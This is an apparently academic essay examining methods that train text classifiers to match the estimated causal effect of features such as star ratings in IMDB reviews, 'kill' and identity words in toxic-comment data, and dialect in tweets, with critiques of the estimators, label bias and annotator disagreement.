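How far the penalty pulls a classifier from the correct effects depends on overlap. Let e be the share of reviews with a given kind of prose that contain a high rating, and τ the average effect. If training minimises squared error plus the penalty, and the network can fit each kind of review freely, the learned effect for prose x is:

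[e(1 − e) · τ(x) + λ · τ] / [e(1 − e) + λ]

With λ = 0.1 and e = 0.5, the learned effect in the ambiguous reviews is 0.31 instead of 0.4. With e = 0.95, it is 0.20. The penalty has the most influence when few reviews break the pattern, which helps if the effect is constant but does harm otherwise.

Bansal and Sharma state their goal as an average, namely that the mean learned effect should equal the feature's true effect. A penalty that required only this would be:

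λ · (E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)] − τ)²

Under this version, the correct function would incur no penalty. (If training computed the mean over batches of 32 reviews, random differences between batches would add about 0.03/32, or 0.001, before multiplying by λ.) However, the penalty would not help the classifier learn which reviews should have the larger effect. A classifier with an effect of 0.4 in the wrong quarter of the reviews would also incur no penalty. Frees and Pollack also use the stricter penalty, which compares the effect in each review with the average.

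The classifiers in the table learned from relabelled copies instead of a penalty, but FEAG's random flipping has a similar fault. To reach a target of 52.5 points, it has to change about 60% of the negative labels to positive when it adds the token, for scathing and ambiguous reviews alike.

The obvious remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each kind of review. Frees and Pollack recommend this, after finding that the meaning of "love" depends heavily on context, but they leave it to future work. Estimating separate effects requires much more data than estimating an average effect. The doubly robust correction relies on errors cancelling out over many texts, so for a single review it is mostly noise. If exceptions were as common in the training data as in the test data, only about 160 of the 1,354 reviews were exceptions, and dividing those among several kinds of review would leave very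 few for each.

People can supply information about individual reviews, which avoids assuming that a rating has the same effect in all of them. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowd workers revised IMDB reviews to reverse their sentiment, and the paper lists changing a rating as one kind of edit. However, a worker who changes a rating may also change other words, so the edited reviews don't isolate the rating's effect. To isolate it, researchers would have to change only the rating and ask people for a new label, which could be the same as the old one.

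Setting the target in terms of odds might be a partial solution that takes less work. If a high rating multiplied the odds of a positive label by nine, it would raise a probability of 0.25 to 0.75, but 0.01 only to 0.08 and 0.90 only to 0.99. The effect on the probability would then be large in ambiguous reviews and small in clear ones, as in Bansal and Sharma's example. Developers would still need evidence that one multiplier suits all reviews.

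### Labels that come before the text

Maas and colleagues took IMDB's labels from the reviewers' own star scores, whereas Bansal and Sharma's causal graph assumes that annotators label the finished text. A score of 4 or less out of 10 counts as negative and a score of 7 or more as positive, and the labelled data contain no reviews with scores in between. According to the documentation of the dataset, formally called the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, each file name includes the review's score, so "200_8.txt" is a review with a score of 8.

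A reviewer who writes "8/10" is thus usually repeating the number that determined the label. Changing the text to "3/10" afterwards would leave the star score at 8 and the label positive. Under Bansal and Sharma's definition of a true effect, the written rating has zero effect on this label.

Their estimator can't detect this, because the reviewer's opinion also affects the label through the star score, and adjusting for the prose doesn't block that path. We can calculate the size of the resulting error in a simple case. Suppose half of all star scores are positive, the prose agrees with the star score in 90% of reviews, and the rating in the text also agrees with it in 90%, independently of the prose. The chances of a positive label are then as follows.

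| Prose | With high rating | With low rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Unfavourable | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

An estimator that adjusted perfectly for the prose would give an effect of 0.49. This is close to the published 52.5 points, even though changing a rating in this example never changes a label. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that the causal graph for IMDB is unknown and that their assumptions may not hold there.

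An effect of 0.49 is still the right target for predicting star scores from reviews like these. The most accurate classifier would learn this effect, because numeric ratings carry information that the prose lacks. Matching it can therefore improve accuracy as long as reviewers keep reporting their own scores. It would be a poor target if people could add "9/10" to a negative review to fool the classifier, because the rating would then no longer reflect the star score.

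Under the labelling rule, T would agree with the label in every review if every rating in the text were out of ten and repeated the star score. Some of the exceptions may come from reviewers who score a different film or one aspect of this one. Others are probably search errors, since "4/" also matches "4/5", a good score, and "9/" matches the date "9/11". A classifier given the original characters could learn to tell these apart, but the replacement preserves only the fact that a match occurred. A classifier may therefore score better on the minority groups partly because it is better at disregarding ratings that the search misidentified.

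Earlier researchers dealt with the issue by deleting the ratings. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 study of film reviews by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, derived its labels automatically from the reviewers' own ratings. *Seeing stars*, published by Pang and Lee in 2005, did the same and removed explicit ratings from the text before training. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that ratings are an artefact because the task is supposed to be inferring sentiment from prose that doesn't state the answer. Deleting ratings is right for that task whatever their estimated effect, but they are legitimate evidence for someone who only wants to predict the star score. When Ross and colleagues changed "7/10" to "4/10", the classifier switched to "negative", which would be the correct label under IMDB's rule if the reviewer had really scored the film 4.

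*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls learning "causal" if the text comes first and somebody derives the label from it, and "anticausal" if the label comes first and gives rise to the text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classes review sentiment as anticausal because the author's sentiment leads to the review. But the order may vary. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes three possibilities: the reviewer rates first and then justifies the rating, the reviewer writes first and then settles on a rating, or an annotator infers the rating from the text.

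Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell from existing reviews whether people had chosen the rating or written the text first. They assumed that people who rate first go by a quick impression, which psychologists have found to depend mostly on the most intense moment of an experience and its end, while people who write first should weigh everything they mention. They measured the sentiment of every sentence in each review and checked whether the star score was closer to the average of all sentences or to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. It was closer to the average of all sentences, the pattern expected from writing first, in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews. This evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the reviewers which they had done first, and a score can be closer to one average than the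 other for many reasons.

Who supplies the label matters more for estimating a rating's effect than whether the label or the text came first. A reviewer's opinion directly influences the star score they give, whether they choose it before or after writing. Writing could also have some influence. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes experiments which found that reporting an emotion in writing can change a person's physical reaction to it, and someone who has typed "8/10" may feel committed to clicking on eight stars. But any such effect can't be separated in the data from the opinion behind both numbers. If other readers supplied the labels, the reviewer's opinion could affect the label only through the text, and the rating's effect would be its influence on those readers. Bansal and Sharma's argument for matching the true effect makes sense for labels from other readers,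 which IMDB doesn't have.

### The word "love"

In IMDB, reviews that contain "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive than those that don't. Frees and Pollack estimated that the word itself accounts for 2.9 points of this difference, using the two-headed network they had tested on planted words. The estimate ranged from 2.3 to 3.4 points across versions of the network trained with different penalty weights.

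They consider the lower figure realistic because of how reviewers use the word. Their search matched the letters "love" anywhere, and ten random excerpts include "beloved", "thriller-lover" and the film title *Love Actually*. In the positive reviews, most uses were neutral or unrelated to the film under review, such as describing a character who falls in love. Several negative reviews expressed affection for something related to the film. One reviewer loved "the original Boogeyman" but disliked the film under review.

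These excerpts make it plausible that much of the 18.4 points comes from other words in the same reviews, but ten examples can't establish the size of the effect. They also illustrate why an average is a poor summary of a word whose effect depends on how it is used. If one use in ten were a statement such as "I loved this film" and raised the chance of a positive label by 29 points, while the others had no effect, the average effect among reviews with the word would be 2.9 points. A classifier trained to respond by 2.9 points every time would respond too weakly to the sincere praise and too strongly to other uses, such as the title *Love Actually*.

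The estimate is also less precise than its range of 2.3 to 3.4 points suggests, because that range reflects only how much the estimate varied with the penalty weight. Frees and Pollack trained the two heads in alternation, as they had in one of their planted-word tests. The average error in that test was between 5.0 and 12.5 points, depending on the planted effect, so even the smallest average error was larger than the effect they report for "love".

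It is also unclear what change in the text the 2.9 points refer to. For a review without "love", Frees and Pollack created the counterfactual by putting the word at the very beginning, where no reviewer would write it. For a review with the word, they masked it. Most of the average could therefore depend on how the network reacts to a stray "love" in front of an unrelated sentence. To avoid this, they also estimated the effect only among reviews that contain the word and got −0.66 points, but they don't trust that figure. In trial runs with planted effects of −50 and 50 points, the same procedure returned about −20 and 3, and their method of planting a word was unsuitable for testing this kind of estimate.

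The problem with IMDB's labels also applies to "love". In Frees and Pollack's causal graph, the writer's intent affects the label only through the text, but the writer also chose the star score. Adding "love" to a finished review would not change that score, so strictly speaking, the word has zero effect on the label, as does the rating. The 2.9 points could be leftover association with the reviewer's opinion.

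Frees and Pollack mainly wanted to explain what influences sentiment, and they don't compare a classifier trained to match the effect of "love" with one trained to ignore the word. The difference in accuracy would probably be tiny. If adding "love" moves a probability by 2.9 points, it can change the decision only in reviews within 2.9 points of the cutoff.

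## Toxic comments: the word "kill" and the names of social groups

In CivilComments, unlike in IMDB, readers rather than the writer labeled each text, as the causal graph assumes. This makes CivilComments better suited to testing whether a classifier should match a real word's effect. But the readers may have been biased, and then a word's effect on their labels would differ from its effect on the correct labels.

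### The experiment with "kill"

Bansal and Sharma chose "kill" as the feature of interest, including forms such as "killing". Only about 3% of the comments contain it, so they first discarded 90% of the comments without it. To strengthen the word's link with toxicity, they then ran the briefly trained DistilBERT classifier from their planted-word test on the "kill" comments. They kept every comment it classified as toxic, but only 5% of those it classified as non-toxic. About 5,000 comments remained for training.

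The published group accuracies imply that about 82% of the test comments with "kill" were toxic, compared with 49% of those without it. The raw difference is therefore about 33 percentage points. The estimated effects, also in points, were:

| Estimate | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Riesz | 15.8 | 15.1 |
| Propensity | 36.3 | 24.2 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that ordinary training gives "kill" slightly too much weight and that the Riesz estimate corrects this. DistilBERT classified most of the remaining "kill" comments as toxic, so adjusting for the rest of the text should bring the estimate below the raw difference. The propensity estimate for BERT is implausible because it is higher than the raw difference.

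Two of the paper's examples show how the Riesz weights work. The comment "maybe it's just burning a bunch of islamist terrorists killed in combat" received a weight of 1.69. Its other violent words make "kill" unsurprising, and any of them could explain a toxic label, so its label is weak evidence about the effect of "kill". A comment containing "strong stated desire to kill people in the name of islamic state" received a weight of 6.13. It has no other violent words, so its label is better evidence about "kill". If the weights are right, "kill" had a 59% chance of appearing in the first context (1/1.69) and a 16% chance in the second (1/6.13).

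Bansal and Sharma describe the context of the high-weight comments as non-violent, but that description is doubtful for a sentence about Islamic State. Mild comments with "kill" should have much larger weights. If the word was originally as common in comments that DistilBERT judged non-toxic as in the rest, the subsampling left it in only about 1.5% of the comments judged non-toxic. The correct weight for those that contain "kill" would then be about 65. An overlap of 1.5% is close to the lowest in the planted-word test, where the Riesz estimates from DistilBERT were off by up to 16.5 points.

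Some of the published weights are also impossible. A correct weight can't be between −1 and 1, because its size is 1 divided by a probability, but two comments without "kill" received weights of −0.56 and −0.82. The network's weights are therefore approximate, and the true effect could differ from 15.8 by several points. The reported standard error of 0.5 reflects only the variation between runs.

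### Results with three different targets

Bansal and Sharma trained FEAG classifiers with two targets, the Riesz estimate and zero. For BERT, they also used the propensity estimate. The table shows accuracy in percent. Product of experts trains the classifier together with a small network meant to learn the shortcut.

| Method | BERT: total | BERT: average group | DistilBERT: total | DistilBERT: average group |
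|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.38 | 65.24 | 79.03 | 65.01 |
| FEAG, estimated effect (Riesz) | 79.66 | 66.25 | 79.38 | 66.36 |
| FEAG, zero effect | 78.87 | 65.88 | 78.48 | 65.35 |
| FEAG, propensity estimate | 78.83 | 63.84 | – | – |
| Deleting the word | 78.40 | 66.02 | 78.99 | 65.84 |
| Product of experts | 79.30 | 65.96 | 79.94 | 67.63 |
| Discarding examples to balance word and label | 77.25 | 67.52 | 77.41 | 69.66 |
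| Group DRO | 73.22 | 67.11 | 75.32 | 69.55 |

With BERT, the Riesz target of 15.8 gave better results on both measures than a target of 0 or the propensity target of 36.3. As expected, the classifier's accuracy on non-toxic comments with "kill" fell as the target rose, from 11.6% with a target of 0 to 10.1% with the Riesz target and 0% with the propensity target. These results are better evidence for matching than those on film ratings, where the propensity target didn't fit the pattern.

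But the differences are small. With BERT, the zero target was 0.8 points lower than the estimated effect in total accuracy, or 16 comments in a test set of 2,000. It was 0.4 points lower in average group accuracy, which is within the variation between runs. With DistilBERT, the gaps were 0.9 and 1.0 points in the same direction, so the estimated effect probably does have an advantage. Bansal and Sharma call the zero target "substantially worse", but "slightly worse" would be fairer. The small gaps are unsurprising because an effect of about 16 points changes decisions only on borderline comments.

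Matching was also not clearly the best method. With DistilBERT, product of experts did better than FEAG on both measures without using an estimate of the word's effect. Discarding examples had the highest average group accuracy with both networks, but it lowered total accuracy by about 2 points.

Non-toxic comments with "kill" were difficult for every method. Even with the word deleted, BERT classified only 15% of them correctly. Much of this is probably due to the subsampling, which removed nearly all the "kill" comments that DistilBERT classified as non-toxic. Most of the remaining non-toxic ones were therefore comments that DistilBERT had misclassified as toxic. Other words in those comments are likely to mislead BERT too, so its errors on them don't prove that it relies on "kill".

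### When the labels are biased

Bansal and Sharma also used their estimator to look for bias among the annotators. The table gives the estimated effect of eight words in percentage points. The last column shows how many of the comments with each word were toxic. About half of all comments in the data were toxic.

| Word | Estimated effect | Share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|
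| gay | 22.3 | 66% |
| racist | 14.6 | 75% |
| black | 12.9 | 69% |
| white | 9.9 | 67% |
| hate | 5.8 | 68% |
| you're | 2.0 | 58% |
| president | 0.2 | 55% |
| guys | 0.1 | 58% |

They expected "racist" to have a high effect on toxicity and "guys" to have none, and they consider both expectations confirmed. They think "gay" and "black" should also have no effect, so they suggest that the high estimates for these words may indicate annotator bias.

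The result for "guys" is as expected, but the one for "racist" is less convincing. The caption of Bansal and Sharma's table gives the expected effect of "racist" as 1, or 100 points, but the estimate is 14.6. That is hardly more than the 12.9 for "black", which they attribute to bias. We therefore can't tell from the size of an estimate whether a word really makes comments toxic or annotators merely react to it. Bansal and Sharma's interpretation depends on what they already believed about each word.

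To see why the estimator can't settle this, let Y be the annotators' label and Y* the correct one. For a given rest of the text x:

effect on Y = effect on Y* + [b(x, 1) − b(x, 0)]

Here b(x, t) is the average of Y − Y*, the annotators' error, for texts with T = t. Only Y is in the data, so the estimator can recover only the sum of the real effect and the bias. The 22.3 points for "gay" could be entirely bias, or a real effect of 10 points plus a bias of 12.3. Labelling more comments in the same way would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how much of it is bias. Some of the 22.3 points could also come from imperfect adjustment for the rest of the text.

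A classifier that matches a feature's effect on Y learns the bias along with the real effect. Suppose a harmless comment without "gay" has a 35% predicted chance of being toxic. Adding 22.3 points for the word raises this to 57%, so the classifier flags the comment. If the correct effect is zero, the method has worked as designed and reproduced the annotators' mistake. Bansal and Sharma recognise this problem and leave matching a feature's effect on corrected labels to future work. They didn't train a classifier to match the effect of any of these eight words.

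The estimates also depend on the comparison, which here is between a comment that contains "black" and the same comment without the word. The effects of "black" and "white" differ by only 3 points, so most of the effect of "black" may come from mentioning race at all. Comments about race may be more heated, or annotators may judge them more strictly. A rule requiring "black" and "white" to have equal effects would allow both words to raise the toxicity score.

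### Setting the effect to zero on principle

A developer may decide that naming a social group should never count against a comment, regardless of the labels. The developer can then set the target effect to zero without estimating the true effect. This protects people who mention their own identity from having harmless comments removed.

Garg and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored "Some people are gay" as far more toxic than "Some people are straight". When they replaced identity words with a placeholder, both sentences scored 61%. When they instead penalised differences in score between a comment and copies with other identity words, both scored 14%. Swapping "gay" for "straight" has no effect on the score in either case, but the placeholder classifier would flag both harmless sentences at the usual cutoff of 50%.

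Making all swaps neutral can also cause errors, because some swaps should change the label. Garg and colleagues note that "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Their strongest penalty reduced the average difference between swapped copies from 0.140 to 0.002 on short non-toxic comments, and overall performance barely changed. But among test comments with identity words, the penalised classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught. The researchers judged that the specific identity mattered in 27 of these. The penalised classifier corrected only 20 of the ordinary classifier's errors, and the specific identity mattered in none of them.

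Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments didn't prevent this side effect. The average difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the network had learned nearly identical representations for all the identity words and used those representations in every comment. The penalty was also less effective for identity words that were not on the training list. Even the strongest penalty reduced their average difference on non-toxic comments only from 0.091 to 0.076.

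In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness does not always mean treating all groups identically. They argue that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it repeats a stereotype. They gave ten language models multiple-choice questions, some of which asked which of two statements was more harmful. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, the two models that did best on existing fairness tests, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always made them worse at recognising relevant differences between groups.

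Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the "correct" answers to questions about harm depend on a value judgement, and someone who rejects that judgement will not see a low score as a failure. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes another explanation for the low scores, which is that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because that rule is easier to apply. Performance improved significantly across ten models when they had to identify the differences before making a decision. A zero target for every identity word in every comment is a similarly simple rule, and one drawback is that it led Garg and colleagues' classifier to miss some toxic comments.

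### Limiting sensitive words without removing them

*Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) seeks a compromise in which a classifier ignores words that reveal a sensitive trait when it doesn't need them, and otherwise uses as few as possible.

Their method has two stages. They first train a model to predict the gender mentioned in a comment from a selection of its words. If the model selects a word with probability p, the word's "energy" is −log(1 − p), so words that reveal gender have high energy. They then train a toxicity classifier that also selects words, and add a penalty for each word i:

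D(i) = e_task(i) + (e_bias(i) − A) if e_bias(i) > A, and 0 otherwise

e_task is the word's energy for predicting toxicity, e_bias is its energy for predicting gender, and A is a threshold that the developer chooses. The gender model no longer changes at this stage, so training can reduce the penalty only by lowering e_task. It therefore discourages the use of every word above the threshold, but a word can remain if it helps enough with predicting toxicity.

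The researchers tested this on 125,071 comments that mention gender. They report F1, a score that combines how many toxic comments a classifier catches with how many of the comments it flags are toxic. They also measured how well another classifier could predict gender from the words in use.

| Method | Toxicity F1 (higher is better) | Gender F1 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.73 | 0.56 |
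| Limiting sensitive words | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Removing gender information from word representations | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial training | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier to hide gender from a second model, removed the most gender information but made the classifier far worse at detecting toxicity. The method from He et al. made gender considerably harder to predict and left toxicity F1 unchanged to two decimals. This is good evidence against removing as much gender information as possible, at least for these methods and this dataset.

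It is weaker evidence that the remaining words have the right influence. One of He and colleagues' example comments is about taking in refugees but "only homosexuals, families and orphans". After debiasing, their classifier no longer used "lip", which hints at gender through "lipstick", but still used "homosexuals". They consider this fair because the word regularly appears in homophobic comments, but that correlation across the dataset doesn't show that the word makes this particular comment toxic. The method also measures usefulness by agreement with the annotators' labels, so if annotators overreact to a word, it will look useful and the classifier will tend to keep it.

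He and colleagues set the limit with a threshold, whereas Bansal and Sharma estimate a target for each word. A low enough threshold removes every sensitive word but reduces accuracy somewhat, and He and colleagues let the user choose the threshold.

### Identity words in recent moderation systems

Commercial systems have had the same problem long after researchers described it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) reports 2024 tests of moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The tests replaced words for marginalised groups with words for the corresponding dominant groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate-speech score in every service, and "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words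 for Latino people often lowered the score slightly. OpenAI's service was the least biased.

The training data may explain much of this. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, 85% of the sentences that contain one of the test's neutral identity words are labeled hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can reduce its error by treating the words themselves as hateful.

Setting the effect of these words to zero would not fix the classifiers' failure to flag some hateful comments. On ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written statements about social groups, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, many of which contain no slurs. Some apparent errors also come from wrong labels. When two of the researchers reread samples of the services' errors, they judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful and 7%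 to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless, depending on the service.

Newer systems built on language models can also flag harmless statements about identity, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a post about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. But Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items in the benchmark and Mistral flagged 40%, so they might have flagged the post whatever its subject. Hu doesn't report error rates by social group. A swap test like the one by Hartmann and colleagues would show whether the mention of coming out caused the flags.

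### When annotators disagree

The discussion so far assumes that each comment has one correct label, even if annotators sometimes miss it. Recent research on annotator disagreement casts doubt on this assumption. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that disagreement about subjective matters such as toxicity often reflects annotators' social perspectives instead of carelessness. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, sorts disagreements by their source. Some are errors, some are cases where both answers are correct, and others arise only because the annotators disagreed about an earlier question.

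If annotators differ systematically, a word's effect on the average label depends on who the annotators are. Let π_a be the share of annotators of type a, and τ_a(x) the word's effect on their labels for a given text. The effect on the average label is:

τ(x) = Σ π_a · τ_a(x)

Suppose adding a word to a comment makes 30% of the annotators change their label to toxic, while the rest keep theirs. The word's effect is 0.30. If the developer recruits more annotators who object to the word, until half of the annotators do, the effect rises to 0.50 even though the text is the same. A developer who trains a classifier to match the "true" effect is therefore also choosing whose judgement it matches.

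Members of a group don't necessarily share a view of its reclaimed slurs, which limits the obvious remedy of asking the people a word refers to. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked group members about three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed, meaning that they use the words among themselves to express solidarity or pride. Annotators judged 100 texts for each slur, mostly posts from X. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.06 to 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The study was small, with 21 completed sets of annotations from people recruited through networks for AI researchers.

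Chance and colleagues also asked annotators whether they would report each text if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers for authors outside the group. The same text can therefore have different correct labels depending on its author. A classifier that sees only the text can at best learn a slur's average effect over the people who might have written the text.

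## Dialect in tweets: many features and unreliable estimates

A dialect shows in spelling, vocabulary and grammar at once, so a developer can't remove it from a comment by deleting one word, as they could with "kill". In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) studied African-American English in 59.2 million tweets from 2013. They looked up the racial make-up of the area each user tweeted from and fitted a model to learn which words go with which demographics. The spelling "sholl" for "sure" was about 1,800 times as likely in the language that the model linked to African-American areas as in the rest. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in that language as in language linked to white areas. Not all African Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African American, so Blodgett and colleagues treat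 these demographics as only a rough proxy for a user's race.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned these tweets into a test for debiasing methods. They kept tweets that the model assigned to one group with more than 80% confidence and used the dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. The task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They labelled the tweets by their happy or sad emojis, then deleted the emojis.

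Sentiment was hard to predict from what remained. A network trained on data balanced by race and label was right 67.4% of the time, and many of its errors were on ambiguous tweets such as "I can't take Amanda seriously". When race was correlated with the label, accuracy rose to 79.5%, probably because the network used dialect as a shortcut.

Elazar and Goldberg used adversarial training to hide the author's race from a second network, but this only partly removed the dialect. On the balanced data, the second network's final accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. But a new network trained afterwards on the same representation predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and accuracy on sentiment had fallen to 64.7%. On the correlated data, the new network predicted race with 60.6% accuracy.

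Kumar and colleagues used the same tweets to test AutoACER, a method that estimates how much race affects the label and trains the classifier towards that estimate.

### A separate target for each feature

AutoACER is meant for developers who have a list of features but don't know which ones are spurious. An earlier method, by S. Chandra Mouli and Bruno Ribeiro, computes a score for every subset of the list, treats the lowest-scoring subset as spurious and trains the classifier to ignore it. This requires a yes-or-no decision on each feature, and a wrong decision can harm the classifier. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the method treated a feature that affected the label as spurious.

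AutoACER avoids this decision by estimating an average effect for each feature on the list and applying the squared penalty described earlier to all of them, each with its own target. The classifier should then almost ignore features with estimates near zero and respond to those with larger estimates. Kumar and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest of a few allowed values, so an estimate of 0.37 for race became a target of 0.3.

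Penalising every feature's average effect can backfire when features work in combination. Kumar and colleagues built an image task from handwritten 3s and 4s, coloured red or green. Red 3s and green 4s had label 1, while green 3s and red 4s had label 0. Changing green to red therefore raises the label by 1 for a 3 and lowers it by 1 for a 4, so colour has an average effect of zero. The same is true of the digit. If AutoACER were applied to both features, it would train the classifier to respond to neither, although together they determine the label. The paper reports an effect estimate only for rotation, which is irrelevant to the label.

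### When the data can reveal the effect

Kumar and colleagues prove that the effect of a feature can be calculated if two conditions hold. The label must depend on nothing but the observed text, and the developer must know how the text would change if the feature changed. Then, with Z standing for the whole text:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ over z: P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | do(T = t))

The last factor describes which texts would exist if somebody set the feature to t, and counterfactual inputs provide this information. The factor before it is the chance of each label for a given text, which the developer can learn from the labelled data. For example, if a tweet and its version in the other dialect both have a 60% chance of a positive label, the dialect has no effect on that tweet's label.

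The result assumes the developer knows P(Y | Z) exactly, even for kinds of text that are rare in the data. In practice, the developer has to estimate it with a classifier, and any shortcut the classifier has learned carries over into the estimate.

A second result covers labels that depend on the features themselves, as in the image task. If the list includes every feature that affects the label, the developer can estimate the effect of one feature by adjusting for all the others, without knowing in advance which are spurious. Neither result applies if something unobserved influences both a feature and the label without passing through the text or the other listed features, because the developer then cannot use the data to separate the feature's effect from the hidden influence.

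Kumar and colleagues say the first result covers the tweets because a fixed rule assigns each label from the tweet. But the rule used the emoji, which was then removed from the text. The tweeter's mood influenced both the wording and the emoji, much as a film reviewer's opinion influences both the review and the star score. If people also use more dialect in some moods than in others, mood is a hidden confounder.

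The way Kumar and colleagues varied the correlation creates a bigger problem, because they chose tweets by race and label together. To make race and label agree in 99% of the data, they kept 99 matching tweets for every mismatched one. Among tweets whose wording, apart from dialect, originally made both labels equally likely, 99% of those kept from one group are positive, compared with 1% from the other. A perfect estimator would give an effect of 0.98 for these tweets, even if changing a tweet's dialect never changed its label. Bansal and Sharma avoided this problem with "kill" by discarding comments based on a classifier's prediction from the text instead of the label.

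### Estimates for features that should have no effect

Kumar and colleagues also generated synthetic texts, for which they knew the true effects. Each text was a list of words from up to three groups. Fruit or flower words had an effect of 0.29 on the label, and words of praise or criticism had an effect of 0.69. Film genres such as "horror" or "comedy" had no effect but tended to accompany praise or criticism. In a harder version, the researchers left out the words of praise and criticism, which made those words a hidden confounder.

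The table gives the estimated effects of genre, rotation and race. The true effect is zero for genre and rotation, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to be zero for race. The columns show how often the feature agreed with the label or, in the synthetic texts, with the confounder. A value of 50% means no correlation.

| Feature | Estimate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
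| Genre, confounder in the text | Direct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Genre, confounder in the text | Riesz | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Genre, hidden confounder | Direct | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Genre, hidden confounder | Riesz | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Rotation of a digit | Direct | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
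| Rotation of a digit | Riesz | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Race in tweets | Direct | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Race in tweets | Riesz | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

"Riesz" means something slightly different here than in Bansal and Sharma's experiments. Kumar and colleagues trained the same kind of two-headed network but left out the correction based on the network's errors, because the corrected estimate was less accurate on their synthetic texts. Their Riesz estimate is therefore a direct estimate from a network trained with an extra loss, which may be why it rarely differs much from the ordinary direct estimate.

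The errors at high correlation have different causes. More data should bring the estimates down to zero for rotation, and for genre when the confounder is in the text, but it would not help when the confounder is hidden. If genre agrees with the missing words in a share κ of the texts, the rate of positive labels differs between the two genres by 0.69 × (2κ − 1). This gives 0.41 at 80% and 0.68 at 99%. The estimates are very close to these values because the networks accurately measured the association between genre and label, which was not an effect of genre on the label.

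The estimates for race probably have the same problem, because the researchers selected the tweets by label. These estimates are lower than a perfect estimator would give, perhaps because the networks could not identify the dialect reliably. The estimates at 50% are consistent with no effect, but balancing a feature against the label can also distort its estimated effect, as in the numerical example in the first section.

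### A guarantee for a different penalty

Kumar and colleagues argue that AutoACER tolerates such errors, and they support this with a theorem about a simplified classifier. Its internal representation is fixed and splits into separate parts, one for each feature. K of the features are causal and J are spurious. The classifier is linear, with a set of weights w_j for each feature, and the training objective adds this penalty:

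R · Σ_j ‖w_j‖ / |τ_j|

‖w_j‖ is the overall size of the weights on feature j, τ_j is the feature's estimated effect, and R is the strength of the penalty. The lower the estimated effect, the larger the penalty for using the feature.

The theorem compares two classifiers with the same total size of weights. Each separates the labels by the widest possible margin, but one may use only the causal features while the other also uses the spurious ones. The objective prefers the causal-only classifier, for a large enough R, if the average over all pairs of a causal feature k and a spurious feature j satisfies:

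average of (|τ_j| / |τ_k|) · η_kj < J / K

Here η_kj is the extra weight the causal-only classifier puts on feature k, divided by the weight the other classifier puts on the spurious feature j. With one feature of each kind, η is at most 1, so it is enough for the causal feature to have the larger estimated effect.

Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for the causal feature and 0.4 for the spurious one, whose true effect is zero. With R = 1, each unit of weight adds 2 to the penalty if it is on the causal feature and 2.5 if it is on the spurious one. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the causal feature and 0 on the spurious one has a penalty of 2, while a classifier with about 0.71 on each has a penalty of 3.2. The penalty is therefore lower for the right classifier, even though the spurious feature's estimate is off by 0.4.

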